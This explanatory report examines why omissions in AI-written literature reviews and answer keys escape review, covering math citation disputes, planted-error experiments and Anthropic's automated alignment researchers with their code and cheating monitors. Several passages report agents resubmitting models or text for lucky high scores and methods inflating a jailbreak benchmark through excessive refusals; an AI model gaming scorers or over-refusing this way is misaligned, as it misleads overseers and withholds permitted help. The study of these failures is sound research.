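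Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes a second case, in group theory, where Astra's main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that none of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade, and it later changed the wording. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge group theorist, said that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas properly in the paper itself, and he blamed the publicity. Miller argued that the omissions pointed to research misconduct but allowed that the system might be unable to find the right citations. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper.

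OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company formalised the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Neither Miller nor Fournier-Facio disputed that the proofs were correct.

OpenAI's next release, in October 2026, was far larger. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, produced by giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many repeat known results, and no confirmed case seems to have surfaced by early December. That is weak evidence that they are all new, since Feng and colleagues had only 13 answers to trace and were still reclassifying one two months after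 Aletheia's run.

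## Planted-error experiments: why omissions escape review

The experts who checked Aletheia's answer to problem 935 found no error, but they missed the earlier comment that used the same construction. Researchers measure how much harder omissions are to find than false statements by planting both in material they have already checked and counting how many of each a reviewer catches.

### Why a missing paper is harder to find

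A reviewer can check a false statement against its source, but to find an omission she has to search the literature again and find what the first search missed. Checking the citations won't reveal omissions, since the best agent in the troponin searches cited only real papers and still missed nearly half of the reference set.

Once someone names a missing paper, checking becomes cheap again, because the reviewer can usually tell from the abstract whether it belongs.

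Language models show a similar difference between judging items and listing them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, study models that write answer keys and tests for grading other models. In one experiment, they gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Given the same words and rule, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, scored an F1 of 77% when it judged the words one at a time and 48% when it listed all the words that fitted.

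Chen and colleagues also state the argument about omissions formally. Let L be the list under review, S the set of items that belong on it, and V the set of all possible items. A perfect judge tells the reviewer whether each item she names belongs to S. She can ask too few questions to check every item in V outside L, and she doesn't know how many items S contains.

- If L contains a wrong entry, one question about that entry exposes it.
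- If L is missing an entry, she can discover this only by naming the missing item. At least two versions of S are possible that agree about everything on L but differ about something outside it. Unless she asks about an item on which they differ, she gets the same answers either way, so she can't be sure that L is complete.

In the earlier example, an agent returns 40 papers, 30 of them relevant. A reviewer who asks about each of the 40 would find all ten false inclusions. If the database holds a million papers, the reviewer could ask about another 100,000 outside the list and still not rule out a relevant paper among the remaining 899,960.

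This holds for people as well as machines, but it only rules out a guarantee of completeness. A reviewer who knows the field may still immediately think of several missing papers. If she knew that exactly 100 relevant papers existed, she could tell that 70 were missing, though she would still have to find them.

A review that only removes errors therefore improves precision but not recall. Removing the ten irrelevant papers raises precision from 75% to 100%, but recall stays at 30% no matter how many times someone repeats the review. A reader may trust the list more even though it covers no more of the literature.

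### Answer keys with two planted errors

Chen and colleagues tested this on 240 answer keys. Each complete key listed the three to eight words that share a meaning in WordNet, a database that groups synonyms. The reviewing model saw the complete key, the key with two wrong words added, or the key with two correct words removed. The wrong words were near misses, such as antonyms or words with a broader meaning. The model had to list which words to remove and which to add, and it received credit for catching an omission only if it named a deleted word.

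| Model | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Correct words removed per complete key | Unneeded words added per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught 71% to 86% of the additions but recovered only 10% to 15% of the removals. The largest model recovered more of the missing words, but it also added five times as many words that the key didn't require.

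The models were also poor at judging words already on the key. Assuming a typical key had five words, the 7B model removed about 40% of the correct words and 71% of the wrong ones, so the 71% partly reflects a general tendency to remove words. When a reviewer mistakenly removes correct items, its removals lower recall instead of leaving it unchanged.

Finding missing words is also harder than finding wrong ones. A reviewer that tossed a coin for each word on the key would catch half the wrong words on average, but it couldn't find missing words this way because they aren't on the key. Someone reviewing a list of papers faces the same difference in difficulty, so it is part of what the experiment should measure.

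### A stronger reviewer

GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, did much better. Chen and colleagues tested it on the synonym keys and on 114 keys based on simple rules. For the rule-based keys, GPT-5.1 was given the rule and all 15 candidate words, so it could find an omission just by going through the list. The researchers then subtracted a false-alarm rate, the share of complete keys on which the model made an unneeded change of the same type.

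| | Rule-based keys | Synonym keys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words caught | 94.3% | 85.8% |
| Complete keys with an unneeded removal | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| Difference | +30.3 points | +20.4 points |
| Missing words recovered | 63.6% | 56.9% |
| Complete keys with an unneeded addition | 54.4% | 84.2% |
| Difference | +9.2 points | −27.3 points |

Before the correction, GPT-5.1 was about 1.5 times as good at catching wrong words as at recovering missing ones. After the correction, only the results for wrong words were clearly positive. The result for omissions on the rule-based keys was 9.2 points, which is within the margin of error of zero, and Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 detected omissions no more often than it raised false alarms.

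The corrected scores don't show that GPT-5.1 was only guessing, because the correction is too harsh. The false-alarm rate counts any unneeded addition, while the recovery rate counts only the particular words that were missing. Suppose a reviewer always adds one random word from the dozen or so that a shortened rule-based key leaves out. It would make an unneeded addition on every complete key but recover a given missing word only about one time in twelve. This reviewer would score about −92 points, so GPT-5.1's +9 and even its −27 are far better than guessing. Some of GPT-5.1's "unneeded" synonyms may also be correct words that WordNet lacks.

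The correction penalizes removals to a similar degree, so it doesn't explain why omissions come out worse. The raw and corrected figures show the same order, and the gap appears even when the model is given every candidate. However, the six- or seven-fold difference comes from small, older models and probably overstates the gap for current ones.

Chen and colleagues treat the extra words as a failure, since adding five wrong words to a key makes it worse. In a literature search, the same behaviour could be useful if someone checks the suggestions before accepting them. Checking five irrelevant suggestions would be worthwhile if it turned up a missing paper, since medical reviewers already screen far more than that for each relevant study.

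The same model may not be able to do that checking, though. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write ten answers to each question, pooled the answers, and had the models judge each word in the pool. Pooling raised recall from 28–42% to 42–55%. But the models judged their own suggestions barely better than chance, and at three of the four model sizes the filtered list had a lower F1 than a single answer. Screening papers may be easier, as the high scores for AI screening in medicine suggest.

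### Reasoning, and how far the results carry over

The Qwen models wrote their lists without first reasoning step by step. On a task where a simple rule defined the set, such reasoning almost eliminated the gap between judging and listing. GPT-5.1's F1 for listing rose from 67% to 98%, the same as its score for judging. Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 88% to 96%, compared with nearly 100% for judging. A model that reasons before listing can apply the rule to each word in turn, much as the GPT model in the PubMed experiment read every record.

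Writing a software test suite has no such rule, and reasoning had mixed results there. Chen and colleagues measured how well the models' tests separated correct programs from incorrect ones. Reasoning raised Opus 4.8's F1 from 65% to 86%, still below the 96% it reached when judging programs directly. GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 56% to 48%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers did not test reasoning on the synonyms.

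Finding relevant papers is probably closer to finding synonyms than to applying a rule about double letters, because relevance is partly a matter of judgment and the model isn't given a list of all the candidates. But a research agent has a search engine, which Chen and colleagues did not give their reviewers. They also didn't tell the reviewers how many words a complete key should have or give them a checklist of areas to cover, and they acknowledge that such help could narrow the gap. The experiment supports the general argument, but we can't use it to predict how many missing papers a reviewing agent would find.

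Chen and colleagues also describe an automated system that wrote school assessment questions and then reviewed its own answer keys. Of the faulty keys, 316 left out a valid answer and 33 included a wrong one. Over successive rounds of review, wrong answers became less common and omissions more common, as the argument implies. This is weak evidence, because an AI grader classified the errors. When it graded the same fill-in questions again, it confirmed only 25% of its earlier failing grades.

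### Finding what is missing with the original in view

A reviewer who has the complete original can find an omission by comparing the two texts. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tested whether language models could do this with poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. Each of 14 models received the original and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and had to list exactly what was missing, which an ordinary file-comparison program could do almost instantly.

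Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average F1, 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also with reasoning, averaged 69.6%. For the two models that Fu and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the score by 7.9% on average and added about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) of output, more than the length of the average input.

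Three of the models also tried the reverse task, finding lines that Fu and colleagues had inserted. Their F1 was about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes, and it dropped by an average of 56.9% when they had to find omissions. The comparison exaggerates how much harder omissions are to find, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter. A model can spot a line about Hogwarts in a poem without comparing the two versions. An irrelevant paper in a reading list is usually less obvious.

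Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. The model can attend to an inserted line because it is part of the text, but a gap leaves nothing to attend to. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. That fits their explanation, but the placeholder also marks where the model should look, which would help whatever the cause.

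These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. *AbsenceBench* shows that omissions can be hard for a model to find even when the answer is in its input. Someone checking a literature search has no complete list to compare against, so good results on this test wouldn't solve that problem.

### Clinical notes, and a partial remedy

An AI literature report can also lose a finding during synthesis, after the agent has read the paper. A reviewer can check for this because she has the source. AI tools that listen to medical consultations and write the clinical notes have a similar problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether another model could catch what such a note leaves out. Their company runs AI checks of this kind.

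Fox and colleagues began with notes that they had corrected against transcripts of the consultations. They made 293 versions with a single fact removed from its main place in the note, and 202 with something added or altered. A judge model read the transcript and a note, then gave the note either a score or a pass/fail verdict. The researchers counted how often the flawed version did worse than the corrected one, with half credit for ties, so random judgments would score 50% on average.

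Eight versions of the judge, which differed in their instructions and answer format, scored between 79% and 94% on added or altered content but between 50% and 63% on omissions. Two of the versions, when run on a Gemini model, scored at least 95% on added or altered content but 55% and 68% on omissions.

In practice, a judge sees only one version of a note and has to decide whether to flag it. The judge that scored highest on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the perfect ones, so its warnings were almost useless. The yes-or-no judges that were told to look for missing information flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the perfect ones.

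Changing the task worked better. Instead of asking whether anything was missing, Fox and colleagues had a model list the important facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. This turns one open question into about 40 that the judge can answer by looking at the note. They compared several approaches on a smaller set of 131 omissions:

| What the judge did | Score on omissions |
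|---|---|
| Gave the whole note one score | 57.0% |
| The same, with a list of facts from the transcript | 63.4% |
| The same, with reasoning but no list | 67.0% |
| The same, with both the list and reasoning | 69.9% |
| Marked each listed fact as present or absent | 78.6% |

Having the list accounts for about a third of the total gain. Most of the rest comes from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Reasoning also improved the detection of omissions, but it improved the detection of added or altered content too, and the gap between the two widened. Only 20 notes in this smaller set had added or altered content, so the widening is uncertain.

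Even the better methods missed most omissions. The method that was best at flagging single notes wrote out the facts and checked them within one long answer. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the perfect ones. A version that used separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the perfect ones, and could name the missing fact. When the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else, both methods usually missed the omission.

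The same approach could help with a research report. An agent could list the main findings of every paper it read and check that the report includes each one or gives a reason for leaving it out. This would catch some of the findings lost in synthesis, but it can't recover a paper that the search never found, because a research field has no equivalent of the clinical judge's full transcript of the consultation.

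### People and missing branches

People can also overlook what a list leaves out, even when it includes a reminder that it is incomplete. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. This one covered reasons why a car won't start, with six main branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

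Other students saw a diagram with three of the six main branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have assigned the failures from those branches to "all other problems". The instructions even said that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The experimenters also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full diagram | Expected "other" with the shortened diagram | Actual "other" |
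|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

With the first shortened diagram, the share of failures that students assigned to "other" should have risen by 39 percentage points, but it rose by only 6. The students attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

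Expertise seems to have helped more than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same diagram. But only 16 mechanics saw the shortened version, and even they missed more than half of the omitted failures in a subject they dealt with every day.

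The experiment measured how much people thought was missing, which is slightly different from whether they could find it. For readers of a literature report, that estimate determines whether they look further. A general warning that the report may be incomplete probably won't be enough, since a similar warning had so little effect in the experiment. In a safety assessment, the missing branch could be an entire way for a system to fail.

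*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) later tested three possible explanations: people may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which category a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important ones (credibility). All three could affect how people review a literature report. A newcomer to a field can recall fewer of the missing papers than a mechanic can of the missing faults, and a long, well-organised report could lead readers to trust its coverage more than they should.

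### When reviewers miss both

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients, some containing planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. A summary from epocrates, a medical reference service, adds that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

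A factual error is easier to find than an omission only if the reviewer checks the facts. Physicians who send a draft unedited will miss both equally easily, so the study does show that reviewers don't always catch an error that is on the page. But physicians may also know from experience what a good reply to a common complaint should contain, and can compare the draft with that. A researcher reading about an unfamiliar topic has no such expectation, so the study doesn't show that missing papers are as easy to notice as false claims.

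Evidence about human reviewers is mixed, even within medicine. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI tools for writing clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer must notice what isn't there.

In research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of their own checking, an "omission error" is a person's failure to act because the aid didn't prompt them. For example, a pilot might overlook falling oil pressure because no alarm sounded. An omission in a literature search, by contrast, is a paper missing from the results. A search omission can lead to an omission error, as when a search tool misses an important critique and a researcher who trusts the tool never looks for one.

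## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and their literature review

In August 2026, Anthropic released a system that does alignment research largely on its own, beginning with a literature review. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for training methods that reduce each of ten common language model failures. Their report is separate from the answer-key experiments by Chen, Chen and colleagues. An earlier Anthropic system, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on a single problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

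### From literature survey to trained model

Each main run targets one failure in one small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. It starts with four "librarian" agents, which run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and search the web in parallel. The first looks for general safety training methods, and the second for methods and benchmarks specific to the failure. The third covers why the failure arises and what can go wrong with the usual ways of measuring it, and the fourth covers recent work on neighbouring topics.

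The librarians read the papers they find and write an entry for each method in a shared survey. Each entry explains the idea, when it is likely to help, and how to reproduce it, including the training settings.

Five researcher agents running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up its first choice as a short paper without results. It then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posts the score to a forum that all five agents can read. Afterward it starts a new session with a file of what it has already tried. The agents can also add entries to the survey.

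Before any training, a monitor (another Claude model) reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, or training data written by the researcher agent or a larger model. A second monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper omits something needed to repeat the experiment.

A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents know the names of these benchmarks but never see the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed:

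Share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The evaluator combines the results on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve all of them. Closing 80%, 50% and 10% of three gaps gives 34%, whereas an ordinary average would give 47%. A method scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved. The evaluator also disqualifies a method if the model becomes significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

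### Results, and the comparison with 28 researchers

| Alignment failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
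| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
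| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never optimised for. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which another model invents scenarios to provoke the unwanted behaviour.

Every reported method made the model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the ten failures. The capability check missed this because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

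For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the failures. They proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so random variation inflates it. In Anthropic's example, deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 85% is an average across the best methods from several runs, and the 20% is an average across six untested proposals. Anthropic puts Claude's lead over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising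 methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison with humans.

In a test closer to how Anthropic might eventually use such a system, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

### Running the system without its literature review

To find out which parts of the system matter, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with some parts removed. Each figure is the best result among the first 150 scored methods.

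| Literature review | Internet access during the run | Shared forum | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

Without internet access, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap when they had a review prepared in advance and 20.7% when they had none. Chen and colleagues conclude that the review appears to help, and that losing internet access does not detectably reduce performance once the agents have a review.

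The evidence for either conclusion is weak. The full system, with both the review and the internet, did only 2.6 percentage points better than the version with neither. Taken literally, the table also implies that disconnecting the agents from the internet improved their work by six points. Each row is a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a setup, its results varied by more than the differences in the table. They call the ordering suggestive.

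Even a reliable nine-point gain would show only that having a review is better than having none. Testing whether completeness matters would require comparing a full review with one missing some entries. The agents without a review could also draw on the many published methods Claude learned in training.

### Methods that follow the literature

For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that Chen and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues say the proposals converged because of the dominant literature on each failure.

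Poor recall could produce the same pattern if the librarians found only the best-known methods. But an experiment on jailbreaks suggests that the agents would converge even with a wider choice. Chen and colleagues started some teams with five different human ideas, one per agent, and others with a single shared idea. They sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured the variety of recent methods in bits, from 0 if all belonged to one family to 3 if all eight families were equally common.

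The teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and the teams with one began at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams were near 0.4 bits in the second half of the run. The agents abandoned most of their available approaches, perhaps because they could see which one led the leaderboard. A survey with higher recall might therefore widen the search only briefly, although it could still help if it added a method that scored better than the others.

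In additional runs on sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues let agents train a method only if a judge model with web search considered it sufficiently surprising given earlier work. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. On the benchmarks, the novelty requirement improved the sycophancy result and made little difference on power seeking. In the Petri audits, however, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary one, while the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training.

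These novelty ratings also depend on recall. As with several of the Erdős problems, an old method will look new if the judge's search misses the earlier paper.

### What the checks cover

Each agent's paper must cite at least five earlier works, but neither monitor is assigned to check whether the agent chose the most relevant ones. After the runs, another monitor looked for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

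Chen and colleagues print the agents' best paper on deception next to the best human proposal, and the comparison shows how a relevant citation can be left out. Both papers describe training Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to give the same answer under pressure as it does without it. The human proposal cites a 2025 study by Irpan and colleagues, who had already used this kind of training to reduce sycophancy in the same model. The agent's paper cites seven works, two more than the rule requires, but omits the Irpan study.

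The omission did not visibly harm the method, which closed 82% of the gap. An agent may have read the study and decided not to cite it. But someone who read only the agent's paper would think the central idea was newer and less tested than it was.

The two papers also cite one source differently. For the same arXiv identifier, the human proposal lists Chua and colleagues, 2024, while the agent's paper lists Chua and Evans, 2025, with a different title. At least one citation must be wrong, probably the agent's, since the identifier dates from March 2024. Anyone who looked up the source would have noticed the mistake, but the monitors checked the agent's paper against its code, not its sources.

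Chen and colleagues do not describe measuring the survey's recall. They could have made a rough estimate by counting how many of the earlier works cited in the 30 human proposals the librarians had also found, because the people who chose those works had published on these failures.

### Missing a method or missing a warning

If the librarians miss a good method, the main consequence is worse performance, because the evaluator will still measure how well the agents' chosen method works. This safeguard exists only because Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks, and it would not help with hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success.

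Another of their experiments suggests how much missing one method could weaken the results. When they allowed only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the agents closed 4.5% of the sycophancy gap. Allowing one more technique, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of a copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents closed 26.4%. These are again single runs, and forbidding a technique isn't quite the same as failing to find it. The agents would see that 4.5% was a poor result, but they couldn't tell whether sycophancy was hard to fix or their survey lacked the right technique.

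Missing a warning about a benchmark would be more serious, because every score depends on the benchmarks. Suppose someone had published evidence that a sycophancy test gives high scores to models that contradict users even when the users are right. Agents that didn't know this would train models to be contrary and mistake their higher leaderboard scores for progress.

Chen and colleagues saw how this can happen when they had agents optimise a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench. Methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that avoided this. They had anticipated the problem and automatically rejected the methods that caused too many refusals. Without that check, the agents' highest-scoring models would have been among the least useful.

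The main system has several defences against a bad benchmark. It uses more than one benchmark for each failure, and one of the librarians looks specifically for measurement pitfalls. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues also read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. But none of their four admission criteria requires a search for published criticism of the benchmark.

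For some failures, the hidden benchmark offers less protection than it seems to. For power seeking, it consists of unused games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark the agents were already optimising. A flaw in how MACHIAVELLI measures power seeking would therefore probably raise the scores on both sets of games. The Petri audits are better evidence because they use different scenarios and a different scoring method.

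Agents can sometimes discover that a benchmark is poor without reading about it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a report on similar experiments at Arcadia Impact, describes agents that had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The agents reached the top of the scale almost immediately, realised that the test was too easy, and built harder ones. They did much the same when the researchers repeated the run.

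In another Arcadia run, agents had to write a blog post for a model to judge. They found that the model's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text until they got a high one. In both runs, the defect was visible in the scores. A test that gives steady, believable scores for the wrong behaviour would be much harder to catch by experiment, so a published warning would be more valuable.

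A warning about a training method can matter too. Chen and colleagues cite a June 2026 paper by Africa and Mani, which reports that the kind of training used in both deception papers can reinforce a model's existing misaligned tendencies. Chen's team had the agents working on Opus 4.8 address all ten failures together partly for this reason. Neither deception paper mentions the warning, perhaps because it was published too late, and deception benchmarks alone would probably not reveal this side effect.

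### Where alignment researchers publish

Alignment research is published in many places, some of which scholarly indexes may not cover. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 707 arXiv papers, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, and 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The counts overstate the forum's share of the research, since a post is usually shorter than a paper, and the balance has probably shifted since 2022.

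Some AI safety topics barely appear in conference papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, classifies all 55,794 papers accepted at three major machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 2,328 were about AI safety, but only nine were about control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is working against its developers. Only five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. Each paper could belong to only one topic, so some control papers may be listed under monitoring. Preprints, reports and blog posts also make up a large part of safety research, according to the post.

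Anthropic's system depends on such sources. Several of its reward hacking tests come from a 2024 Alignment Forum post. The librarians search the open web, so they can reach forums and company blogs. Chen and colleagues print only one survey entry, which a researcher agent added during a run. It cites two arXiv papers and a company blog post.

A tool that relies on a scholarly index may do worse. Google Scholar has listed some forum posts, sometimes under the wrong title, but no published figure seems to exist for how many alignment posts it or Semantic Scholar covers. Following citations may not find the missing posts either, because forum posts usually cite each other with ordinary links, which a citation database may not record.

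Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the managing editors of a planned alignment journal, hope to improve this. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they propose to publish conceptual and theoretical work that deserves closer review than a blog post gets but is a poor fit for machine learning conferences. The journal would provide citations, permanent records and stable indexing. That would make new papers easier to find but would do little for the thousands of existing posts.

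### Recall on alignment literature

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much of the alignment literature an AI search finds. TaxoBench covers alignment, but its 21% recall is an average across surveys on many aspects of language models.

Kirchner and colleagues came close to measuring the recall of a list compiled by people. They had extended a 2020 collection of arXiv papers by hand and suspected that it lacked recent work, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. This added 4,621 papers to the original 707. If all the added papers were alignment papers, the original list contained about 13% of the combined total.

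The true share was probably much higher because the classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one alignment paper and one other paper that alignment researchers had cited, it would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. Kirchner and his colleagues didn't report how many of the added papers were relevant. Kirchner later co-wrote the report on Anthropic's system.

The best recent evidence comes from *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of the field with about 800 links. On its *Methodology* page, the reviewers warn that AI scrapes "miss lots of things". They collected more than 3,000 candidate links and had a language model filter them by relevance and sort them by topic, but found systematic omissions. They then used a more cautious filter and went through the links by hand. They don't report how many relevant papers the model had dropped, so its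 recall can't be calculated.

They had particular trouble finding critiques. They searched Google Scholar for papers citing the work they had found, followed links between LessWrong posts and searched by hand. They still describe their coverage of technical critiques as likely "severely lacking".

Any recall figure for Anthropic's librarians is therefore an extrapolation from other fields, and the 20% to 40% found in machine learning tests could be too high or too low. The librarians may find a larger share of the relevant work on methods, because Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures and the researcher agents keep searching throughout the run, but a smaller share of critiques and of theory that appears only in forum posts.

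## Safety assessments built on incomplete evidence

In Anthropic's automated system, a poor training method gets a poor benchmark score, which limits the harm from an incomplete literature review. A developer deciding whether to deploy a new model has no comparable score for the main question of whether the model would do something dangerous if it had the chance. The developer has to judge from indirect evidence, and that judgment will leave out any evidence the search missed.

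Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices, leading developers to deploy a misaligned model believing it is safe. They leave sabotage by agents out of their critique, and they also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, since developers would then at least know they had failed.

### From experiments to a probability

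The overall safety assessment may be a formal safety case, a company's risk report or one person's considered opinion. Developers hope for a low estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, but the estimate also has to be calibrated. If they assign a 5% risk to each of many models, about 5% of those models should turn out to be scheming. A low estimate that is badly calibrated is dangerous because it gives developers a reason to go ahead.

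Some of the work behind the estimate is easy to check. Code for an experiment runs or fails, and experts agree on whether a proof is valid. Bowkis and colleagues follow Jan Leike in calling these crisp tasks. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, though people judge some of them reliably, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. Reviewers tend to make the same mistakes on these tasks, so adding more reviewers doesn't help much.

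Developers can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on model organisms, and probes that read a model's internal activity. One hard-to-supervise task is deciding how far a good result on a substitute applies to a stronger model in a real setting. Another is combining many results that may share a flaw. In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues add the task of steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough.

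Other fields survive errors of judgment because later work corrects them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment can't rely on later correction, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

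That argument is too strong for current models, because mistakes that show up in use can still lead to corrections. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, after a wave of misalignment incidents. The argument applies fully only to a model that could cause irreversible harm.

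### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to spot

Human research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find:

- Developers train agents partly on human approval, which weeds out the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes unlike people's. One might name a file scheming_test.py and so tell the model under test what the test is for, which a reviewer may not think to check.
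- Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of separate human teams.
- Agents can produce far more research, so an assessment may draw on more results, with dependencies among them that are harder to see.
- A method for aligning a superhuman model might depend on arguments that people can't follow.

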